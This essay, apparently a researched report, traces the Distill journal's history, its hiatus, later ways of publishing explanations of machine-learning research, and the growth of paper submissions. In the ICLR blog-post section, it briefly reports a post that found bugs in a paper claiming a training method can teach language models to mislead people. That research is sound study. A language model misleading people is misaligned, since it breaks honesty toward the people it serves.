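In an August 2018 update, the editors reported that turning a mental picture into a working diagram had also exposed gaps in Goh's thinking, because momentum evened out the differences between directions in surprising ways (Distill, 2018). This fits Olah and Carter's claim that a good explanation can change the idea itself. However, the editors were describing an article they had published and admired, and they didn't compare what readers learned from it with what those readers would have learned from a PDF.

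### Readers, citations and output

In their 2018 update, the editors reported that Distill had attracted more than a million unique readers and over 2.9 million views. The journal's papers averaged 23 citations each in Google Scholar, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors warned that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes few papers can more easily make most of them influential. Distill had published only 12, so one or two very popular articles could account for much of the average.

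Some Distill articles came with notebooks, web pages where readers could run and change the code behind a diagram. More than 6,000 readers opened one, about 3% of those who viewed the articles with notebook links. The editors were pleased that an interesting new experiment could take only minutes to run. But the low share suggests that nearly everyone came only to read, even though they could open a notebook with one click.

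The number of articles grew after 2018, but not in the way the founders had planned. The table covers 2016 to 2021 and uses the catalogue ML Anthology for every year except 2018, for which it uses Distill's front page. It leaves out the 2018 update and the 2021 hiatus statement. The 2016 articles came out before the official launch.

| Year | Articles | Articles outside a thread | Articles with Olah or Carter as an author |
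|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 2021 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 43 | 28 | 22 |

Distill published two threads, each a series of short articles that built on one another. One was about reverse engineering a neural network and the other was about self-organizing systems. These threads account for the apparent growth in 2020 and 2021, while the number of other articles fell from eight to five and then three.

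Both threads presented new research. Clear write-ups of new results stop research debt from growing, but they don't reduce the debt a field already has. Distill published guides to older ideas until the end, including two introductions to graph neural networks, but only a few each year, in a field that was producing papers very quickly.

### The charge of favouritism

Olah or Carter helped write just over half of Distill's articles, and critics noticed the pattern early. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson wrote that Distill appeared to be a Google house journal. Google owned its web address and employed 21 of the 26 authors he counted. The founders had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson found no sign that it existed as a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and an adviser and got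 no reply.

Anderson also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors. He evidently counted each person once per article. Olah accounted for six of the 12, Carter for five, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor after his article came out, for one. Only three people were involved, but the problem looks worse when counted by article, because Olah or Carter had co-written seven of the ten that Distill had published by then.

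Anderson advised Distill to separate itself from Google and add an editorial board and a layer of management. Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publications, not Distill, needed to adapt. He pointed out that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishers.

Downes was right that Distill had earned an audience without a conventional publisher, but its popularity didn't resolve Anderson's point about independence. Distill had invited that criticism by calling itself a journal, because people expect a journal, unlike a blog, to be willing to reject its owners' work.

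Distill's editors could not handle their own articles, and when there was a conflict of interest, the journal appointed an outside researcher as acting editor and published that person's name. Conflicts were hard to avoid because few people made interactive articles about machine learning, and most of them knew one another. Some authors became editors because they had shown they could do the work. The editors turned down several articles by their colleagues to avoid the appearance of favouritism, even though they thought readers would have found the articles valuable.

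### What the editors stopped believing

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors said they no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal.

They had expected publication in Distill to change how institutions treated unusual work. They came to think that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. Olah told Rob Wiblin in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021) that publishing in a journal would sway only a small group of institutions in between.

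The editors gave no figures or examples of hiring decisions, and Distill was a poor test of the theory anyway. Most of its early authors worked at Google, so they needed academic credit less than someone seeking a permanent university job. Distill also published too few articles for many hiring committees to have come across one. The editors' experience shows that one small, new journal couldn't change how universities judge people. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if universities themselves decided to give credit for explanations.

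The editors had also expected that a venue would lead more people to write such articles. They now thought the main obstacles were the effort involved and the need for a rare combination of scientific and design skills. Olah told Wiblin that he hadn't been an exceptional artist or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he might have been the best in the world at combining the two.

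In the same interview, Olah imagined a tutorial that counted as much as an ordinary paper but took five times more effort. Someone hoping for promotion would do better to write five papers. Effort and reward are therefore harder to separate than the hiatus statement suggests, since authors care about the reward for each hour of work. Distill tried to make a tutorial count as one paper, but by Olah's figure it would have had to count as five to reward the effort equally. He concluded that most people who write such tutorials do it out of passion, and that no realistic career incentive would do much to change that.

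The editors still thought Distill had been valuable. They credited the mentoring, the template, the articles by people involved in the journal, and the encouragement and community that authors found there. A blog, a workshop or a group of friends could provide all of these. But because Distill was a formal journal, a teacher could recommend any of its articles to a student and be fairly confident that it was good. The editors may have undervalued this benefit to readers.

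### Helping authors and then rejecting them

Editors gave some of the early articles more than 50 hours of help. The 2018 update gave a range of 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors considered this hidden work comparable to writing a short article of their own, and it left them feeling that they were always falling short.

The help often came too late to be most useful, because a mentor can do the most good before the author has settled on a structure, and submissions arrived after that point. A mentor can also choose a few people with similar interests, whereas a journal has to deal with whoever submits. Many authors had no idea how much work remained.

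The same editor then had to decide whether to accept the article. Rejecting an author's work after championing it for weeks was hard on both the editor and the author. Some authors offered editors co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work. But accepting it created a conflict of interest and added to the number of articles by editors, which critics complained about.

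Distill tried to fix this in 2018. It ended the mentoring policy and said it would judge only complete articles, as submitted. It also made it easier to appoint acting editors, and planned to recruit more editors and expand cautiously into other subjects. In 2019 it published eight articles, only two of which had Olah or Carter as an author. The new policy may have helped, although by default it didn't cover articles submitted before the change.

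Removing mentoring from the rules didn't solve the problem. Articles had to meet the same standard, and most authors still couldn't reach it on their own. In 2021 the editors wrote that each article still took significant work, and several volunteers had burned out. Even with Goh, who was a pleasure to work with and needed no help with the code, the editors spent tens of hours commenting on the text and diagrams of the momentum article.

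Review got worse as the editors tired. They had wanted it to be quick and closely involved, but they had already acknowledged in the 2018 update that it was slow and indecisive for some authors. By 2021 they thought it had become much like review at an ordinary journal, and they weren't sure it improved articles enough to justify making authors wait.

### Why the editors didn't hand it over

The editors considered finding successors but decided against it. They thought much of Distill's value lay in showing "a weird and idiosyncratic vision" of scientific publishing, and they felt protective of it. They wanted to preserve the journal as it was rather than dilute it with weaker editing.

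The editors also thought that continuing half-heartedly could do harm. Distill's existence might deter people who could run something similar better. People discussing the future of publishing often cited it as a model, which was awkward because its own editors no longer believed in it. They felt they should tell others how hard the work was if a passionate team couldn't sustain this level of editing for even a small number of articles.

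The argument about crowding out others is reasonable, but it is an equally good argument for handing the journal over. A paused journal still has its name and reputation, and someone starting a rival has to explain why it won't end the same way. In 2025 Topos Institute noted that Distill still had no successor. It thought the team's work was superb but its methods were too hard for others to copy, since each article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer.

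The editors recommended that most authors publish their own articles instead of using a journal, either on separate websites or on some future equivalent of arXiv for interactive work. A standalone site could be as neutral as Distill because it didn't belong to any one author or employer. The editors also doubted that every paper needed formal review. They thought that for every paper on a subject like COVID, where the public has a strong interest in preventing misinformation, there were thousands read only by the few researchers who would have to review them.

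One of Distill's experiments suggested an alternative. In 2019 it published six comments on a disputed paper about adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a machine-learning system, and the paper's authors replied. Olah recalled that people spent months on these comments, which were in effect reviews. The editors concluded that reviewers will work much harder when a paper matters to the field and their contribution is visible.

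Distill remains on hiatus and no longer accepts submissions. Its overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now describes it as a journal that "operated 2016-2021" and calls the hiatus indefinite. The last articles on its front page are the two about graph neural networks, which appeared after the announcement because the pause didn't affect papers already under review. The old articles and the template are still available.

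### Would paid editors have saved it?

In the hiatus statement, the editors blamed burnout on conflicting goals and impossible standards, and they didn't discuss paying anyone. Yet the mentoring looks manageable for someone with no other job. Distill published 13 articles in 2020, its busiest year. Helping with all of them at 80 hours each, the top of the 2018 range, would have taken 1,040 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. Rejected submissions, correspondence and review would have added to that, but two full-time editors could probably have coped. For volunteers with demanding research jobs, even a quarter of that load would have taken up many evenings and weekends.

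The prize's $125,000 endowment might have paid one editor for about a year, but the donors gave it to reward finished explanations. Distill lacked people with time to help finish them, and judging the entries created more work.

One sympathetic outsider argued that a journal like Distill needs at least two full-time editors who share its vision. In this view, researchers who try to run one part-time and delegate to junior staff will soon burn out, because for at least the first six months, training people who don't yet have the right taste takes longer than doing the work alone.

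Hiring would have been difficult for the same reason. The work needed people who could follow current research and were also good at design, and most people who are good enough at research would rather do research than manage a journal. A salary would have paid for the time of someone who already had both skills, but hiring researchers and designers separately wouldn't have replaced that person.

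Paid editors would have fixed the slow reviews and much of the exhaustion. They would still have had to reject authors they had helped, unless Distill had some editors help authors and others decide which articles to accept, which would have been easier with a larger staff. Salaries from Google or OpenAI could also have strengthened the complaint that Distill was a company's house journal, a problem that an independent grant would have avoided.

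If Distill had given up the journal format, it would have had no acceptance decisions to make. The editors would not have had to reject people they had mentored, and they could have published their own articles or become co-authors without seeming corrupt. Olah later regretted running Distill to the expectations of a scientific journal when it could have had the freedom of a blog. Procedure had taken enormous amounts of time and left him less energy for writing and for helping other writers.

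Neither change would have made articles much quicker to produce. Before Distill, Olah spent 50 to 200 hours on most of his blog articles, even without referees, acceptance decisions or other people's work to edit.

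## Explaining research without a journal, 2021 to 2025

Some researchers had already self-published in the way Distill's editors recommended. The machine-learning researcher David Ha and his collaborators had used Distill's free template to publish their article *World Models* on its own website.

Distill's editors thought this could even improve reviewing. Authors often ask colleagues for comments before submitting a paper. The authors want to move quickly and the colleagues want to help someone they know, whereas a journal's referees are overworked and have no reason to hurry. But asking colleagues works best for authors who have knowledgeable friends. The editors accepted that journal review can reach junior researchers with nobody else to ask, but doubted that it helped them much.

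Researchers who publish on standalone sites also have to make sure they get credit for their work. In a 2025 essay for the Topos Institute, Hamidah Oderinwale pointed out that Google Scholar favours PDFs from scholarly journals, so web articles are harder to find. A permanent identifier like the ones Distill gave its articles requires fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep.

### A company that employs the explainers

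Olah and Carter carried on at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, where they joined the interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work. The team publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site grew out of Distill's series on reverse engineering a neural network and applies the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to its home page, the team would once have submitted this work to Distill, but after Distill's hiatus it followed Ha's example and made websites instead.

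Anthropic pays researchers salaries to write the explanations, so nobody has to write them in their spare time. Other researchers cite the articles much like journal papers. For example, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites a 2025 article with 27 authors listed and "Transformer Circuits Thread" in place of a journal's name.

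The team also publishes rougher work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team included minor points it was unlikely ever to write a paper about, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Most researchers share such points only in conversation.

Readers don't expect a company's website to be independent, so the team can publish its own work there without being accused of favouritism, as Distill was. For the same reason, readers can't assume that an outsider has checked an article published there. The Thread also doesn't help graduate students elsewhere who want to explain other people's discoveries. The Thread was still active in the summer of 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of new posts, lists an article from 6 July about a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and reason with.

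### The VISxAI workshop

Distill's editors also recommended VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. It began in 2018 and takes place at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. Authors submit "explainables", which are interactive articles or notebooks, and can use Distill's format. They may attach a conventional paper, but VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) warned that the explainable had to stand on its own and that reviewers might ignore the paper. Distill's founders had complained that most venues did the opposite, ignoring unconventional work unless it came with a paper.

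VISxAI's programme had 12 explainables in 2024 and seven in 2025, compared with the 13 articles Distill published in its busiest year. Several dealt with existing research. *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, one of the 2024 winners, is about Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The 2025 programme, for the *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability*, included a guide to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions.

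Authors get a short talk and a chance at an award, and they have to find time in their jobs or studies. The organizers have other jobs too, at places such as Apple, Google DeepMind and MIT. But they run only one event a year, and their call for submissions doesn't offer the kind of editing that exhausted Distill's volunteers. IEEE VIS scheduled the ninth workshop for the afternoon of 9 November 2026 in Boston.

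### Blog posts at a conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, has had a track for blog posts since 2022. The organizers started from much the same complaint as Olah and Carter: blog posts were useful but earned little recognition, so most bloggers were established researchers or companies with design teams.

The track offers peer review and the chance to present a poster at the conference. Reviewers don't know who wrote a post, and ICLR asks them to consider how clearly it teaches as well as whether it offers new insights. The organizers rejected Distill's standard of more than 100 hours per article, saying they wanted ideas and clear writing rather than elaborate interactive graphics.

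The track published 22 posts in 2024. According to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*, it accepted 48 of 96 submissions in 2025, more than the 43 articles Distill published in total. In April 2026 it published 56. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2024 asked for posts about work already published at a leading venue, while later calls also invited new perspectives, social questions and ideas that hadn't worked, so some of the growth may come from posts that the earlier rules would have excluded.

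The posts in ICLR (2026) vary a lot. In one, Clara Meister explains UnigramLM, a method for splitting text into the pieces that a language model reads, because there didn't seem to be a clean derivation anywhere. Meister also shows where a widely used program differs from the mathematics. The lack of a clean derivation is poor exposition in Olah and Carter's sense, and one person with the right knowledge could do something about it.

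One post verifies earlier research rather than explaining it. In it, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind a paper from the previous year's conference, which had argued that a common training method can teach language models to mislead people. They found major bugs, and when they corrected them for one experiment, the evidence for the paper's claims disappeared. Other posts present ordinary research in a friendlier format, including one on a faster way to do a standard matrix calculation.

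Posts must not advertise their authors' own earlier papers, which pushes people towards explaining other researchers' work. Authors still choose their subjects, and nothing directs them to the ideas that most need explaining. At least five of the 2026 posts offer a new way to think about diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, though several explanations of a popular subject may suit different readers.

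### Wentworth's call for distillers

The most deliberate attempt to recruit explainers came from people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Raemon had already quoted Olah and Carter's essay at length on an alignment forum in *Distillation & Pedagogy* (2020). In March 2022, Lizka urged readers of *Distillation and research debt* to consider distillation as a career.

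A few weeks later John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Call For Distillers* (2022). He had recently taken about two months to turn some rough mathematics into a readable post, and didn't think the result was very good. He thought many of his colleagues were worse at explaining, and that the field had room for people who could work out the intuition behind someone else's mathematics and why it was interesting.

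Wentworth described two possible jobs. An independent distiller would choose published research, explain it and use the explanations to apply for grants. His example was Rob Miles, who makes videos about alignment. An adjunct distiller would work directly with a researcher or team, as Mark Xu had done when he wrote up ideas from Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Xu was doing this as a route into technical research, and Wentworth expected that to be common.

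This arrangement could fix one of Distill's problems, because an adjunct distiller can help before an article's structure is settled. But it needs a researcher with time to spare. One distiller took about three days to explain one of Wentworth's posts, though understanding the mathematics took only two or three hours of that. Wentworth spent about two hours reading drafts and talking it through. The distiller still wasn't satisfied, and thought the main point had turned out to be fairly obvious.

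### Contests and fellowships

Within weeks, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley announced a distillation contest. *Calling for Student Submissions* asked students to choose a piece of alignment research, explain it more clearly and add a new example or application. In the contest, "distillation" mostly meant explaining one existing post or paper. One commenter objected that Distill had never been about distillation in this sense, because it focused on very high-quality presentation.

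The contest received 48 entries from 26 universities. Five people who worked on alignment did the judging, with two of them scoring each entry. They awarded 17 prizes worth $9,000 in total:

- $2,500 for first place
- $1,250 for second place
- six prizes of $500
- nine prizes of $250

Running the contest took roughly 130 to 150 hours, or about three hours per entry. The Berkeley judges had an easier job than the organizers of the Distill prize, because they had agreed on a scoring system and each entry was a piece of student writing.

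Adam Khoja of Berkeley won with an explanation of one of Wentworth's research programmes, and Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second. Wentworth, asked for feedback by the organizer, judged Khoja to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. One of the $500 winners was a Cambridge entrant listed as Callum McDougal. A Callum McDougall, probably the same person, was among the 27 people who wrote the Anthropic article that Goodfire cited. If so, a contest for explainers helped to find someone who went on to do research.

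That would count as a success by the contest's own standards, because its main purpose was to recruit students to alignment, and useful explanations were only a possible extra benefit. Other projects from the same period also combined explaining with training or outreach. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* described a study group, and *USD20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* (2022) announced a $20,000 fund for explanations aimed at the public.

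AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that Miles started, came closer to offering a job. The *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* paid up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time writing and editing in 2023, with funding from the donor organization Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* offered at least five more places from July to October, and the organizers planned to choose fellows mainly by how well they wrote and helped others during a three-day writing event.

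The fellows wrote short answers that summarized key ideas and linked to further reading. For a later event, *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* told volunteers that they didn't need much technical knowledge. Beginners can write such summaries well, and the summaries help newcomers find their way around the field, but they involve far less reworking of ideas than Olah and Carter had in mind.

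The results disappointed some of the people who had wanted more distillation. *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, a critique of the call and the contest, objected that relying on encouragement and money assumes that plenty of people already know how to explain things well. It argued that almost nobody does, and that without other measures the field would get a lot of mediocre explanations. One reader agreed that most distillations, including some of their own, had taught the writer something but were useless to nearly everyone else. A regular on the forum later admitted to flinching at posts with "distillation" in the title.

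Wentworth broadly accepted the criticism. He replied that the call had taken little effort to write, but "I do not think it addressed the primary bottleneck". He was more hopeful about funding than the critic, because good explainers should be unusually easy for funders to identify. Their work is public, and funders can test their own understanding of an explanation by trying to use it. The critic preferred to study what makes explanations work and turn the findings into techniques that people could learn, much as students learn to write proofs.

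### Effort and skill

Distill's editors had blamed the effort and rare skills the work required. The attempts that lasted either reduced one of these obstacles or paid to overcome it.

| Attempt | Who paid for the time | What explainers received | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Anthropic | Salary and citations | Publishing in July |
| VISxAI | Authors, or their employers and universities | A talk and possible award | Ninth workshop scheduled for November |
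| ICLR blog posts | Authors, or their employers and universities | Peer-reviewed publication and a poster | 56 posts in April |
| Berkeley contest | Mostly the students themselves | Prizes for 17 entries | Ended in 2022 |
| AISafety.info fellowships | Donors | $2,500 a month | Both 2023 rounds over |

Anthropic had the resources for this work and employed several people with the rare skills it required. Adam Pearce, who had won an award at VISxAI in 2023, wrote the article Goodfire cited with Olah, Carter and others. ICLR's blog post track asked for less effort and did not require design work. Its growth suggests that Distill's editors gave up on venues too quickly, since recognition does seem to attract authors when a post doesn't take 100 hours. But the posts that a researcher can write alone in a reasonable time are mostly text, and few are likely to explain their subjects as well as Goh's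 sliders explained momentum.

The contest and fellowships supplied money but little skill. Three months is enough to write many introductory answers, but hardly enough to become good at both research and explanation. In *Another call for EA distillers*, Hazell (2022) had asked for a permanent role or small team to summarize important ideas for the effective altruism community, which overlaps with the alignment community. Most of the money went to temporary projects instead.

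### Cognitive compilers

Oderinwale's essay tries to make good explanations easier to produce without making them plainer. It starts from the argument that explanation has not kept pace with the volume of new knowledge, but it doesn't measure either of them.

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into one that a machine can run. Oderinwale uses "cognitive compilers" for tools that translate technical research into something people can understand, and counts Distill as one. People would still write the explanations themselves, but they would build them from parts that others could reuse.

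Oderinwale's example is t-SNE, a method that turns complicated data into a flat map of points. A biologist might use it in a paper without explaining why the map looks as it does or how far to trust it. Distill published an interactive guide to t-SNE in 2016. Under the proposal, the biologist could embed the relevant diagram in the paper and cite its makers, and readers could experiment with it. If 200 papers used an interactive diagram that took 100 hours to build, that would be half an hour of work per paper.

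Much of the technology already exists. arXiv has begun offering papers as web pages, which can hold interactive diagrams in a way that PDFs can't. Building the first collection of explanations is harder, and Oderinwale acknowledges that it would take a lot of work. Reusing explanations helps most with methods that many papers share, and does little for a new idea that nobody has explained yet or a difficult proof that only a few people need to read.

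Oderinwale hopes that readers will contribute, as they do on Wikipedia and on nLab, a wiki for mathematics, physics and philosophy. But alphaXiv already lets people comment on arXiv papers, and most papers there have no comments. Oderinwale suggests that researchers may worry that criticizing their peers will hurt their careers, and concedes that a better interface might not persuade them to contribute. It is also harder to credit people for their work on a wiki, because it is harder to see who wrote what.

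To credit people who write explanations, Oderinwale proposes comparing an explanation's citations with those of other explanations instead of research papers, and counting how often people reuse it. A shared publisher could register permanent identifiers for small projects. Oderinwale also wants projects to measure whether readers understand more after reading, so that funders have a reason to pay.

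## Papers growing faster than readers can follow, before and after language models

Researchers submitted 42,152 papers to arXiv in October 2026, a monthly record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Kat Boboris of arXiv compared September submissions across years: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. Submissions took about eight years to double and then almost doubled again in two, as annual growth rose from roughly 10% to 40%.

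A count of submissions measures how much text people produce. It doesn't measure how many papers report something new and true, or how many true findings nobody has absorbed yet. These three quantities can grow at very different rates. Splitting one study into three papers adds text but no findings. A computer-certified proof that nobody has worked through adds to both the true findings and the unabsorbed ones. Only unabsorbed findings add to research debt, and they are the hardest to count.

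Keeping up also depends on reader-hours, the time that people qualified to read a result can give to it. Suppose a field has N researchers who each read for *h* hours a year, and it produces *k* papers per researcher. The average paper can then get

*hN* / *kN* = *h* / *k*

hours of expert reading. N cancels out, because people who join a field bring reading time as well as papers. If researchers read for 200 hours a year and write two papers each, there are 100 reader-hours per paper, however large the field is. If AI helps them write four papers each and they read no faster, there are 50. Boboris reported a sharp rise in submissions per author, which is the kind of growth that spreads readers more thinly.

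This is an average, so it doesn't show which papers get the hours. Research from before large language models (AI systems that write prose, code and proofs) suggests that a field's size alone can cause problems.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that as technology advances, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialize more narrowly and rely on teammates for the knowledge they lack. Jones expected this burden to hold back economic growth.

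In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) drew six predictions from the theory and tested them on data about individual inventors, including their age at first invention, specialization and team size. The evidence was consistent with all six. The theory could also explain why doctorates have become longer and academics collaborate more. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Jones found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors do their most important work at an older age than those of a century ago.

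*Against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post, reviews similar evidence but disputes the explanation. Other causes are possible. A shortage of academic jobs can lengthen training, expensive equipment can make teams larger, and an ageing population of scientists will make more of its discoveries late in life.

Jones's theory is about what people need to know, so a bad paper adds nothing to the burden of knowledge if newcomers can safely skip it. True findings add to it, especially when nobody has explained them well. Jones's evidence can't separate research debt from the difficulty that would remain even with perfect textbooks, but the history of forcing suggests that the debt can be a large part of the burden.

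### Why crowded fields stick to famous papers

The rate at which papers arrive can also harm a field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) proposes two ways this could happen.

Overloaded readers and reviewers don't have time to consider every new idea on its merits, so they place each paper by its relation to work they already know. An idea that doesn't fit is less likely to get published, read or cited, so authors learn to tie their work to famous papers and avoid anything too unfamiliar. Each new paper then adds citations to the papers that already have the most.

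The second is competition among new ideas. An idea normally spreads from one group of readers to the next, and it won't get far if each group is already busy with another new idea. Chu and Evans compared a field to a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, the pile settles after each one, and occasionally a single grain sets off an avalanche across the whole pile. When grains fall quickly, they set off many small slides that interfere with one another.

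Chu and Evans tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The pattern is easy to see in electrical and electronic engineering because the field grew so much.

| Papers published that year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Slightly above 20% |
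| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Slightly above 20% |

Across all subjects, the most-cited papers in the largest fields received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. The order of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. On a scale where 1 means no change in order, the predicted figure was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000.

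Chu and Evans estimated that, among papers published in 1980, those that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a field of 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field of 100,000. Such a fast rise suggests that readers in the larger field weren't finding important papers gradually through the reference lists of other papers.

Finally, they used a measure of disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on. They predicted that 49% of papers would be disruptive by this measure in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

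In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans treated a field's age as the most serious alternative explanation to its size. Researchers in a young field may try many directions and then settle on a productive set of ideas, which attracts more researchers and gives them the same papers to cite. Chu and Evans found that size still had a significant effect after they controlled for the passage of time, though they couldn't rule out other causes. They also found that experienced researchers cited the famous papers more as their fields grew, which fits crowding better than the idea that each new generation learned a narrower list of classics.

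Some of the pattern may be arithmetic. The top 50 papers are a much smaller share of a field of 100,000 papers than of a field of 1,000, so a few chance citations are less likely to change their order. The shares in the table avoid this problem because they compare percentages. Longer reference lists could also make papers look less disruptive, since a later paper that cites more works is more likely to cite older ones too.

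Progress might also continue in specialties too small to show up in the data. Chu and Evans acknowledged this and said nobody could yet classify papers finely enough to check on a large scale. Olah and Carter had predicted that crowded fields would break up, and a researcher in a specialty with 500 papers a year may be coping fairly well.

Citations are evidence of attention, so they are a better measure of how much research is understood than a count of papers, but still a poor one. Authors can cite a famous paper for appearance's sake without opening it, and citation data can't show how many of the neglected papers deserved more readers.

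### Conference submissions in 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552. In 2025 it received 12,107, according to an official email in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* The 2025 figure excludes papers that the organizers rejected without review. If the 2026 figure includes them, submissions didn't quite double.

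The other two large machine-learning conferences have grown as well. The forum user root counted 19,797 submissions to ICLR in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*. NeurIPS published its figures in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| Conference | Recent submissions | Earlier submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 24,661 in 2026 | 12,107 in 2025 | 2.0 times in one year |
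| ICLR | 19,797 in 2026 | 7,243 in 2024 | 2.7 times in two years |
| NeurIPS | 21,575 in 2025 | 9,467 in 2020 | 2.3 times in five years |

Submissions to ICML doubled between 2025 and 2026 while the acceptance rate stayed at about 27%, so the number of accepted papers doubled too. Spending an hour on each paper accepted in 2026 would take more than three years of full-time work. Reviewers may just pick the best quarter of whatever arrives, so the steady rate doesn't mean that twice as many papers were good. It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from AI tools, since many people have taken up machine learning because the subject is booming.

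Every submitted paper takes up reviewers' time before it has any ordinary readers. NeurIPS (2025) had 21,921 technical reviewers, slightly more than its number of submissions. If every paper gets four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. The 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, had about 11 papers each. These loads are manageable, but the conference has to find thousands more competent people every time it grows. Su and Su wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions had been growing exponentially and the pool of good reviewers much more slowly.

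In 2026 ICML required every author with four or more submissions to serve as a reviewer, and the organizers could lower the threshold to three if they needed more reviewers. The rule makes the people who need the most reviews do some reviewing themselves, although it doesn't make them good at it. The conference also tried to discourage "thinly sliced contributions", the term Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues used in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* for many papers with small variations on one theme. Ten such papers may need 40 reviews and contain only one finding between them. Agarwal and colleagues thought generative AI was making the problem worse.

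### How much more people write with AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of AI's effect on individual researchers' output. It uses 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). It leaves out the core AI subjects, where output was growing quickly anyway.

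To detect AI writing, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often particular words appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to flag later abstracts that looked AI-assisted. They treated authors as having adopted AI from their first flagged paper onwards, and compared the change in their output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

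After adopting AI, authors posted an estimated 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than they would have without it. If everyone in a field wrote 36.2% more papers and read for the same number of hours, the reading time available per paper would fall by about 27%.

The increase was largest for people who probably found writing in English hardest. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed researchers' backgrounds from their names and institutions. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and 89.3% on bioRxiv among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% on arXiv among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers may therefore contain real findings that language barriers had delayed or kept from being published, though a count of preprints can't confirm that.

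Kusumegi and colleagues didn't show that AI caused the increase. Researchers with more to write may have been more eager to try it. Authors also had to post a paper to count as adopters, which people are more likely to do during a productive spell. But the detector missed people who heavily edited the AI's text, and some of them would have ended up in the comparison group, making the difference look smaller than it was.

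The data stop before AI systems could do much of the research as well as the writing. Submissions to arXiv rose 96% between September 2024 and September 2026. A 36% increase from AI use, on top of the old 10% annual growth, would have raised them by only about 65%, even if nobody had used AI at the start and everybody had by the end. More capable models and interest in AI itself probably each explain part of the difference. Avasthi (2026) reported that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years.

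### Polished prose and weak papers

Busy readers use the quality of the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still works. They scored abstracts for complexity, using sentence and word length, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. These scores are useful support because publication within 18 months at most is a crude test of quality, particularly in fields with slow journals.

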